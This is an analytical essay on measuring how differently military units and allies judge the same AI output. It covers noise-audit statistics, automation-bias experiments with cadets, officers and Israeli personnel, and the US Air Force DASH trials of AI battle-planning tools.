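Many military judgments are numbers, such as a threat rating from 0 to 100 or an estimate of how many trucks a brigade needs. The best-known method for comparing them is the noise audit, from the 2021 book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. An earlier Harvard Business Review article, also titled *Noise*, opens with a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but gave very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

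An audit deliberately has different people judge the same cases. In *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Cowen, 2018), Kahneman describes the original audit. An insurance company wrote realistic cases like those its underwriters handled every day, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud. About 50 underwriters read the same cases and priced each one. To measure the noise, the researchers took two underwriters at random and divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise*, one underwriter charges $9,500 and the other $16,700. The difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the result is 55%.

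*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% between underwriters and 43% between the adjusters who decide how much to pay on a claim. (Kahneman gave Cowen somewhat different figures, 50% and about 58%, before the book appeared.) The company's executives had expected about 10%, which was also the median guess of 828 executives in various industries. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that an investment firm had given its analysts the same accounts for one company and found that their valuations differed by 44% on average.

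Nobody at the insurance company had known about the problem. In an interview with Frueh (2022), *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, Kahneman suggested that this was because underwriters never learn whether they set the right premium, but grow more confident anyway as they keep agreeing with their own earlier decisions. Two air-defence crews that seldom learn what their tracks turned out to be could both become confident in the same way, even if their habits were quite different.

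A noise audit meets the first two conditions for a same-input exercise, but the insurance audit compared individuals in one firm and involved no AI. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak asked how noise differs between countries. Kahneman had no answer and said he would have needed many more years to study it. The size of the insurance result is therefore not a basis for predicting how far Polish and American staffs will differ.

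The word "unwanted" matters in a coalition. Differences that come from national caveats are not noise, because the alliance has accepted them in advance.

### Level noise and pattern noise

Percentage differences suit prices but not threat ratings. If two units rate a track 5 and 10, their ratings differ by 67% of the average. If they rate it 90 and 95, their ratings differ by 5%, even though the gap is five points in both cases. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is a better measure for ratings.

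Suppose three units rate three threats from 0 to 100:

| | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Threat 3 | Unit's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Unit B | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Unit C | 60 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| **Average** | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The noise is the distance of each rating from the average for its threat. Differences between the columns don't count as noise, because the threats ought to get different ratings. Across the three threats, Unit A is 10 points above the average every time. Unit B is 10 below, equal to it and 20 below, and Unit C is equal to it, 10 below and 10 above. The squares of these nine distances add up to 1,000, so the variance, which is the total noise (or system noise), is 1,000 / 9, or 111.1.

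Part of the disagreement is level noise, which occurs when one unit consistently gives higher ratings than another. The three units' average ratings are 70, 50 and 60, and the overall average is 60, so the level variance is (10² + 10² + 0²) / 3, or 66.7.

The rest is pattern noise, which arises when units differ in how they respond to particular cases. If Unit B were 10 points below average on every threat, it would have rated them 50, 30 and 70. It rated the second threat 10 points higher than that and the third 10 points lower. Unit C is average overall, so it would have given 60, 40 and 80, but it rated the second threat 10 points lower and the third 10 points higher. Unit A has no pattern noise. The squares of these four differences add up to 400, and dividing by the nine ratings gives 44.4. Adding this to 66.7 gives the total of 111.1.

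Only the variances add up in this way. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) gives cancer doctors the formula, in which the square of system noise equals the square of level noise plus the square of pattern noise. Taking the square root of each variance here gives the noise in rating points, which is 8.2 for level noise, 6.7 for pattern noise and 10.5 for system noise.

All three units nevertheless put the threats in the same order, rating the third threat highest and the second threat lowest. If they had one interceptor each, they would all aim it at the third threat. If their orders were to engage anything rated above 75, Units A and C would fire at it and Unit B would not. Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that relative judgments tend to be less noisy than absolute ones, so it would help for organisers to ask for a ranking as well as a rating. A ranking alone would not show Unit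 B's reluctance to use the top of the scale, which matters if its commander acts on a fixed threshold.

American judges have shown both kinds of noise. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences that 208 federal judges chose for the same 16 imaginary offenders. Differences between the cases explained 45% of the variation in prison time, and differences in the judges' overall severity explained 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions, meaning that the effect of one factor depended on another. Of that, 22.8 percentage points were pattern noise that the researchers could trace to particular facts about a case. The largest part, 11.7 points, came from disagreement over how serious robbery is compared with fraud.

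The researchers could trace the patterns because they had built the 16 cases from seven facts, such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime, and balanced the extremes of each fact across the cases. An air-defence exercise could vary speed, altitude, IFF reply and AI confidence in the same way. If one service reacted strongly to a missing IFF reply and another to speed, the difference would show up as pattern noise even if both gave the same average rating.

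The result also depends on which decision the organisers measure. For the time that offenders would spend under supervision, differences between cases explained 1% of the variation, and differences in judges' general severity explained 55%. Two staffs might likewise agree closely on which target to strike but hardly at all on how long to watch it beforehand.

### A unit's inconsistency with itself

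Some of what looks like pattern noise may be inconsistency. Unit C could have rated the third threat 90 because it always takes such threats seriously, or because its watch officer had just come from a tense briefing. Kahneman and colleagues call the second kind of variation occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues could not separate it from lasting differences because each judge sentenced each offender only once.

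Disguised repeats can separate disagreement between units from inconsistency within a unit. If a unit rates the same threats twice, half the average squared difference between the paired ratings estimates the variance due to inconsistency. If the paired ratings typically differ by 10 points, the estimate is 100 / 2, or 50.

Comparing this figure with the pattern noise requires a slightly different calculation. Dividing the 400 by nine describes only these nine ratings. Analysis of variance, the standard method for estimating what other units and threats would show, divides it by four, because only four of the nine ratings can vary freely once the averages are fixed. That gives a pattern variance of 100, of which about 50 would be inconsistency and about 50 lasting differences between the units. The estimate for level noise happens to stay at 66.7. Pattern noise is therefore smaller than level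 noise in the nine ratings but larger in the estimate, which is a good reason not to read much into a table with three units.

### Agreement and accuracy

A noise audit doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If two units rate the same track 30 and 80, at least one of them is wrong. But people who all agree may still all be wrong, as *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* notes, citing Kahneman and colleagues.

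Suppose two other crews accept all 100 of the labels that Units A and B saw. Their raw agreement is 100%, but each gets 20 tracks wrong. Units A and B agreed on only 72% and got 14 wrong each. An organiser who looked only at agreement would rate the less accurate crews higher.

For numerical judgments, Kahneman explained the relationship to Nesterak with an equation:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

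Bias here is the units' average error. Suppose a track's correct threat rating is 40. Without AI, three units rate it 30, 40 and 50. Their average is correct, so bias is zero, and the average squared error is 66.7, all of it noise. The software then wrongly rates the track 80, and the units move to 65, 70 and 75. They now agree more closely, so noise² falls to 16.7, but their average is 30 points too high, so bias² is 900 and the average squared error rises to about 917.

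Showing every unit the same output makes shared errors more likely. Kahneman told Cowen that pooling opinions works only when people's errors are independent. If they share a mistake, pooling keeps it, and each person becomes more confident because the others agree. A commander who asks three staffs for a second opinion may find that all three repeat the software's output.

### Reporting agreement

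Organisers should therefore report agreement separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. For Units A and B, the totals already given allow only one way to divide the tracks:

| AI label | Both accepted | Only A accepted | Only B accepted | Both rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80 tracks) | 66 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Wrong (20 tracks) | 0 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 30% |

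The two units never accepted the same wrong label. A headquarters that accepted a label only when both units did would have avoided all 20 errors, but would also have rejected 14 correct labels. It would have got 86 tracks right, the same as either unit alone, but with a very different mix of mistakes. A unit that disagrees with its neighbour can therefore be a useful check, and a single agreement score for all 100 tracks would not show this.

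When the tracks are split by whether their labels were correct, kappa is −0.04 for the correct labels and −0.21 for the wrong ones, so within each group the units agreed slightly less than chance would predict. The overall kappa of 0.18 is positive only because both units accepted correct labels more often than wrong ones. Signal detection measures score each unit against the truth, so they show more directly how well it tells correct labels from wrong ones.

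Organisers also need to measure how often the units agree without AI, for comparison. Suppose crews from the same two units, working without labels, identified 60 of the 100 tracks the same way. They agreed on 50 of the 80 tracks that the AI labels correctly and 10 of the 20 that it labels wrongly. The software would have raised overall agreement by 12 percentage points. But on the wrongly labelled tracks, agreement would have dropped from 10 to 6, because Unit A tended to follow the errors and Unit B did not.

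If several crews from each service take part, organisers should also compare agreement within services with agreement between them. Twelve crews, four from each of three services, make 66 pairs, of which 18 are within a service and 48 are across services. If pairs from the same service agree on 80% of tracks and pairs from different services agree on 65%, the services probably differ. If both kinds of pair agree on 72%, the disagreement is between individual crews, and it would be wrong to report it as a difference between the army and the navy.

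Each figure needs an uncertainty interval. For the wrong labels, 6 agreements out of 20 give an interval of roughly 15% to 52%, while the interval for the correct labels is about 73% to 89%. The kappa of 0.18 has an interval from about 0 to 0.36, so 100 tracks are barely enough to show that the units agree more than chance would predict. Zapf and colleagues recommend bootstrapping for coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa. In most of their simulations, the usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that were too narrow. In bootstrapping, a computer draws 100 tracks at random from the original 100, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the coefficient. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

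Kowalska and colleagues add that counting related cases as separate evidence, such as both eyes of one dog, also makes an interval too narrow. Ten tracks from the same simulated raid are related in the same way, so the computer should draw whole raids rather than individual tracks. Intervals based on drawing tracks apply only to the crews that took part, and conclusions about whole services depend on the number of crews.

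### Scoring written plans

A staff that receives a recommended plan may respond with three pages of text. No two responses will match word for word, so the organisers have to convert them into scores before measuring agreement.

Organisers usually measure disagreement by having experts rate the plans without knowing who wrote them. An assistant removes names, unit symbols and letterheads, puts every plan into one format and shuffles the order. At least two raters then score each plan separately before discussing any. If every rater scores plans from every unit, a lenient rater cannot make one service look better than another. Blinding may still fail because a naval officer's vocabulary is easy to recognise. Asking raters to guess which service wrote each plan would show how often it fails.

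Raters should answer narrow questions, such as whether the staff kept the AI's recommended target, whether it checked the location against a second source, how many aircraft it committed and how much risk to civilians it accepted. Kahneman gave Frueh similar advice, based on research showing that job interviewers predict performance better, though still not well, when they judge each quality separately and leave the overall verdict until the end. The raters' scores can go into the same calculations as any other answer, with kappa or alpha for yes-or-no items and level and pattern noise for ratings.

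Raters also add noise, so organisers must report how well the raters agreed. Zapf and colleagues had four experienced pathologists independently assess 50 breast cancer samples without seeing the original diagnosis. Agreement ranged from 10% on the rate at which tumour cells were dividing to 96% on another feature. The pathologists agreed no better on features they assessed partly by counting cells than on those they simply estimated, so an item that sounds objective may not be. Organisers should try out each item on a few old plans and drop or rewrite any that the raters cannot agree on.

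Sibony told Sperling-Magro and Fusaro that only about a quarter of a typical workplace performance rating reflects the employee's actual performance, and that the rest is noise. If ratings of military plans were equally noisy, a difference between two staffs could easily come from the raters. Averaging several raters helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

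Here *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same plans. If *r* is 0.25, four raters have a reliability of 0.57, and it takes 12 to reach 0.8. If better questions raise *r* to 0.5, four raters reach 0.8. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Four retired officers from one service may share a view of what a good plan looks like, and averaging their scores would not remove its effect.

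A single expert's opinion is also a weak answer key. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined the human answers used to score AI systems on everyday reasoning. Noise in those answers shifted estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. Those questions were as simple as whether a sentence was plausible, and experts are likely to differ more over whether a staff should have moved a brigade.

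A language model can score hundreds of plans overnight, but organisers would have to measure its consistency as they would a person's. Suzuki's tests of commercial language models found verdicts that changed when the same request was repeated, although Kahneman told Frueh that an algorithm gives the same answer whenever it gets the same problem. Organisers should also not use the model that produced the original recommendation, because it may give high marks to the staffs that followed its advice.

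## What controlled experiments have found

The largest experiment on how people handle AI advice in a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed about 1,000 adults from the general public in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In 2025, researchers gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

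### The aircraft task

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The five practice rounds had no time limit, and participants learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so the picture did not always show enough to identify the aircraft.

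After the first answer, a supposed teammate recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first one or change it. The survey randomly varied three things about the recommendation:

- whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it
- whether the recommendation was correct

These combine into eight conditions. In the ninth, no recommendation arrived and the first answer stood.

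Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong, so the adviser was right about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers. An algorithm described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than one described as still in testing. Participants had little chance to discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds. The experiment can show how a description of an AI changes people's behaviour, but not how well they would use an AI that matched the description.

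### Knowledge of AI

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. An adviser that is right half the time will contradict about half of a person's first answers, regardless of the person's skill. If participants changed their answer only when the adviser contradicted them, they did so in about 46% of those rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it from news or friends, and experience of programming and AI applications. When the advice came from an AI, their model predicted that people with the least background would switch in 20% of rounds, those in the middle in 25%, and those with the most in 16%. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the same holds in armed forces, a unit that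 has used AI a little may follow it more readily than novices or experts would.

The 16% figure is uncertain because few people had much background in AI. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of some 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias because it includes people who replaced a wrong answer with a right one. A more informative figure in the appendix shows that, among people who had done badly in practice, about 50% of the switches made on an algorithm's advice led to the right answer for those with little background in AI and nearly 70% for those with more.

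How the survey described the adviser also affected how often people changed their answers. When it presented the adviser as well tested, people switched most often for a human analyst, but when it presented the adviser as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI. More skilled people relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

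### Missing results by country

The 2023 preprint reports no results for individual countries, though the survey could have shown whether people in one country follow AI advice more readily than people in another. Its statistical models include a separate term for each country to keep lasting national differences from distorting the other findings, but the tables omit those terms.

With about 1,000 people per country and nine rounds of advice each, the data could probably reveal a difference of only about two percentage points between two countries, assuming that answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. A gap of that size might still come from differences in how the surveys were done. One polling company surveyed the United States and Russia and another surveyed the other seven countries, and the Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers. Civilians' habits may also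 be a poor guide to those of their country's armed forces.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). For only the trials where the advice was wrong, the modelled rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice accuracy, and background and trust in AI. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance.

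Their results on correct advice are less reliable. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were equally reluctant to accept it. But the trial totals seem to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start, and the supplement has no breakdown. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or 89%. Cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often.

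A rough correction is possible if first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, where the public got 52% right:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as reported | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice, estimated | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |
| Did not follow correct advice, as reported | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |
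| Kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice, estimated | 30 of 59 (51%) | 304 of 382 (80%) |

By these estimates, the cadets were more likely than the public to reject wrong advice and to accept correct advice. But the estimates are uncertain. They imply that the public followed wrong advice more often (35%) than correct advice (20%), which suggests that people's first answers were more accurate in the test than during practice. If the public got 65% of first answers right, both rates would be about 28%. The estimate of 30 rejections by cadets would also change considerably if the AI had been right in slightly more or fewer than half of the trials. Kahn and colleagues could resolve this by publishing separate counts for people who initially agreed and disagreed with the AI.

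Someone who rarely changes an answer will rarely follow wrong advice. The cadets changed fewer answers than the public, so their low rate of automation bias could come from a general reluctance to change answers, skill at spotting bad advice, or both. In signal detection terms, reluctance is a higher threshold for accepting advice, and skill is a higher *d′*.

The paper reports two sets of switching rates without explaining why they differ. In its summary tables, cadets changed 14% of their answers after advice and the public changed 23%. In its comparison of advisers, the overall rates are roughly half as high, at 6.5% and 11.6%. Only this second set separates the results by adviser. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets switched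 about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The well-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment, though it is generally sensible to consider a system's test record.

### Other explanations for the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it because the two groups differed in several other ways.

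The public took the survey three years before the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. Yet they attribute part of the cadets' greater background in AI (0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public) to the spread of AI tools since 2022.

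Nationality is another possible cause. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets at an American academy with 702 people from nine countries, and their model does not adjust for country. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would be fairer, but if the 702 people were split evenly among the countries, only about 78 would be American.

The cadets may also have tried harder. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course grade. Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones may matter more to someone about to join the Army than to a member of an online panel. The cadets' greater skill at the task is a less likely explanation, because the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy.

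Their model provides little evidence that knowing about AI protected the cadets. When it controlled for whether someone was at West Point, neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice. The model might have missed a real effect, though, because it tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background, whereas Horowitz and Kahn had found that switching rose and then fell as AI background increased.

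The study also tested only one kind of automation bias, errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an air-defence crew overlooks an incoming aircraft that its software missed. The survey could not detect errors of omission because participants had no chance to change their answer when no recommendation arrived.

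### American officers' trust in AI

In experiments with more senior American officers, researchers have asked about trust without giving the officers any advice to follow. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College, mostly majors, colonels and their naval equivalents.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies many features of a scenario to estimate the effect of each. Every officer read nine scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The scenarios varied nine features, including the technology's precision, who regulated it, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust in each case, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

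Civilian deaths affected trust most, lowering it by 0.31 between the fewest and the most deaths. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with none. Whether adversaries or allies used the technology too made no clear difference. Lushenko also showed officers the same scenario before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

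In the second experiment, which Lushenko (2023) reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, each officer read one of five scenarios. Four varied whether the AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether people or machines oversaw it, and the fifth, for comparison, specified neither. Trust was lowest for strategic decisions under machine oversight, where it was 18.8% below the comparison group. Officers supported using AI for tactical decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it. Two headquarters could therefore both support using a system even though one of them doubts its output.

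Neither experiment shows whether officers would follow a particular recommendation. The officers came from an Army college and a Navy college, but Lushenko reports no comparison between the two. In the conjoint experiment, naval officers also rated an Army system, so a difference between the colleges could reflect familiarity with ground combat as much as attitudes to AI. Lushenko says the five-scenario experiment used a convenience sample of available officers and that this sample does not represent the US military or its branches.

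This work includes only indirect evidence on allies. Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues (2025) in which senior British officers considered largely the same factors when judging military AI. This suggests some common ground, but forces that consider similar factors can still reach different decisions if one gives more weight to civilian deaths and another to speed. Lushenko notes that researchers lack evidence on how cultural differences shape military trust in AI.

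### Israeli military personnel

A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, measured decisions about strikes in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) for military targeting, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

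The main finding was that participants were reluctant to rely on the AI. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI-DSS (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

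The results are evidence that soldiers do not automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But preferring a human source is algorithm aversion only if the machine's information was at least as reliable as the human's. Lower approval for the AI's recommendations also does not prove that participants examined them well enough, because they could have approved too many strikes from both sources and slightly fewer from the AI.

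More detailed information might also reduce differences between allies when only some of them can see the sources behind a label. This is a guess, because the experiments did not compare countries, but a coalition exercise could test it by giving every staff the same explanation.

### Differences between services and allies

None of these experiments compares how two services or two allied forces respond to the same AI output. The Israeli participants preferred human sources, while the West Point cadets hardly distinguished between humans and AI, but their tasks also differed. The Israelis were deciding on strikes that could kill civilians, while the cadets were identifying pictures of aircraft. People may become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so the tasks alone could explain the contrast, without any national difference.

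The West Point study comes closest to a same-input exercise but meets the conditions only in part. Cadets and civilians did the same task separately and received the same kinds of advice. However, the survey assigned the advice at random, so two people looking at the same aircraft could receive opposite recommendations. Random assignment is acceptable for comparing group averages, but measuring how often two units agree requires showing both the same recommendation on each case. The study also tested individuals rather than crews, so it cannot show whether a crew corrects one member's mistake or spreads it.

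Researchers could easily repeat the survey at the US Naval Academy or at Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches. With about 236 people from each academy, as at West Point, a difference between academies of less than about five percentage points in how often cadets follow wrong advice could easily be chance. Kahn and colleagues also propose laboratory experiments with teams, to test what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in an AI than its accuracy warrants. If two services had different procedures, cadets who respond alike on their own might act differently in a crew.

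## What military exercises have tested so far

Survey experiments measure how individuals respond to advice on a screen. Military exercises add working crews, time pressure and realistic plans, but usually without the controls needed to compare one unit with another. The best-documented examples are the US Air Force's trials of AI planning tools, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

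### How the DASH trials work

A DASH event lasts about two weeks. It takes place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas that belongs to the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, an Air Force unit that tests command software. Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. Programmers from several companies and one military team build AI tools for a particular decision, and the participants try them in a simulated battle.

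Each of the three trials in 2025 covered one narrow step in command. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the Air Force has mapped more than 50 decision points to work out which ones software could take over or support. Military researchers also collect data on the crews' performance and workload. The public gets only a few headline figures, mostly in articles by Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer. The officers she quotes often call these figures initial.

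### DASH 1

The first trial, in April 2025, focused on deciding which actions toward something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then faced "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

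With the tools, average decision time fell to about a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did without it, and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said that machine errors were "on par with human error". If that means the same share of answers was wrong, the software also produced three times as many invalid solutions.

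The run without AI came first, which weakens the comparison. By the second run the battle managers had practised, and the new scenarios may have been easier. Practice is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but it could account for part of the gain. Having half of the crews start with the software would have shown how much practice contributed.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes a single mixed staff of Canadians and Americans that went through both runs, so the trial could not show whether the two nationalities used the software differently.

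### DASH 2 and the invalid options

The second trial, in summer 2025, required crews to choose the best available weapon for a given target. Programmers watched crews do this without machine help and designed their tools around what they saw. Human-only teams then competed against teams that had the software.

Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley said the software was about as accurate as people.

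Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the trial, gave different figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People took about 16 minutes to produce three options, and the software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten. By these figures, the software produced about three times as many options, but about 400 times as many per minute.

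Claude also said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said, for example, that the software might recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering cloud cover. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. Henley mentions one case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

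Even a modest error rate matters when there are so many options. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70% were valid, 90 of each 300 would be invalid. Checking all 6,000 for ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. A real crew would look only at the top few, but the published results don't show whether invalid options reach the top of the list or whether the crew notices them there. The eight seconds also don't include the time a person needs to check the answer.

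The infrared example would make a good planted error for a same-input exercise because the recommendation looks reasonable, and catching the error takes specific knowledge that one service may teach more thoroughly than another. In DASH 2, though, several teams were building different tools, so two crews with the same problem could receive different advice.

### DASH 3 and the shared briefing

The third trial, in September 2025, brought in British operators alongside Canadians and Americans. Six companies and the military software team built tools that generate courses of action, which are sequences of steps for achieving a commander's aim. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* describes problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel as it drifted. Participants had an hour to solve them.

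The results favoured the software much more than those of DASH 2 did. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and evaluators judged 48% of these viable and tactically valid. The tools worked up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's options were valid.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, told Breaking Defense that the comparison had plenty of caveats. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. The inputs were therefore nearly identical, as a same-input exercise requires, but the people struggled to remember so much new material, while the software retained all of it. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could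 use them. The human planners apparently didn't get a reworked version, which might have helped them too.

The organisers had deliberately made the task hard. Most participants knew Air Force air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified approximations of real weapons data, which let foreign officers and civilian companies take part but meant that nobody could rely on the figures they used at work. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well these crews normally plan.

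The 97% has a different problem: it is the best tool's score, which luck may have raised. If all seven tools were equally good, with 90% of their options valid, and evaluators checked 30 options from each, the top scorer would most likely get 29 out of 30, or 97%, by luck. Such luck cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the other tools' scores would show what a crew could expect from a typical tool. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives those scores or says how many options the evaluators checked.

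Weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, is another reason for caution. Because of limits in the simulation, human controllers introduced weather by hand in DASH 3, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus. A high score in DASH 3 is therefore weak evidence that the tools had learned to avoid the cloud problem. Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations (the incorrect or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce), but 3% of even the best tool's options failed the validity test.

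All of these percentages describe the plans that people or software produced, not which of the software's plans a crew would have chosen. A crew that picked at random from the best tool's options would get an invalid one 3% of the time, and a crew that checked them well would do better. Two crews could differ widely in how often they chose an invalid plan, even if the tool's score stayed at 97%.

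### British and Canadian operators

DASH 3 included British, Canadian and American operators, but the organisers did not treat it as a coalition comparison. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the allied operators "were sitting just as the U.S. operators were" and that his team rotated them through. The group also mixed junior and senior people. The published results do not separate operators by nationality or seniority.

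Crews of mixed nationality suit a test of software, because they show whether the tools work for a range of users. Comparing countries would require separate crews from each one. If the Air Force kept a record of who accepted which recommendation, it could already look for differences between individuals, though they would have seen different tools and worked in mixed crews.

Operators' attitudes also changed during the event. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, told Henley that she began as a sceptic but trusted the software more as she used it, though she considered some outputs only "about 80% solutions". Operators who started with the best tool and those who started with the worst could have finished with very different opinions of AI. To attribute such a difference to nationality, organisers of a rotation like this one would first have to record which tools each person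 had already used.

### More services, but mixed crews

Capstone 2025, a separate experiment by the same Air Force unit two months later, had the widest mix of services and allies. DefenseScoop's *Air Force capstone tests AI joint integration for battle management* (2025) lists participants from the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps and from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They tried AI tools for targeting and for changing plans during a mission. Capstone events measure whether such tools improve speed and accuracy, but there appear to be no published figures comparing how the services or countries used them.

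In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three decisions from the 2025 trials in a larger event called MASH, or Multi-DASH. Space Force members worked beside Air Force battle managers, while four allied countries observed. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could do five or six. This is one officer's account, and his team had also had a week to practise. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends resembled those of the previous trials.

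Two features of MASH are relevant to same-input exercises. The programmers gave all the companies' tools a common interface, so the screen looked the same whichever software was running behind it. But they also sat behind the participants and changed the tools in response to their comments. Henley reports that the number and quality of plans rose markedly in the second week. Rapid changes are useful for developing software, but they mean that crews in the second week were not using the same system as crews in the first.

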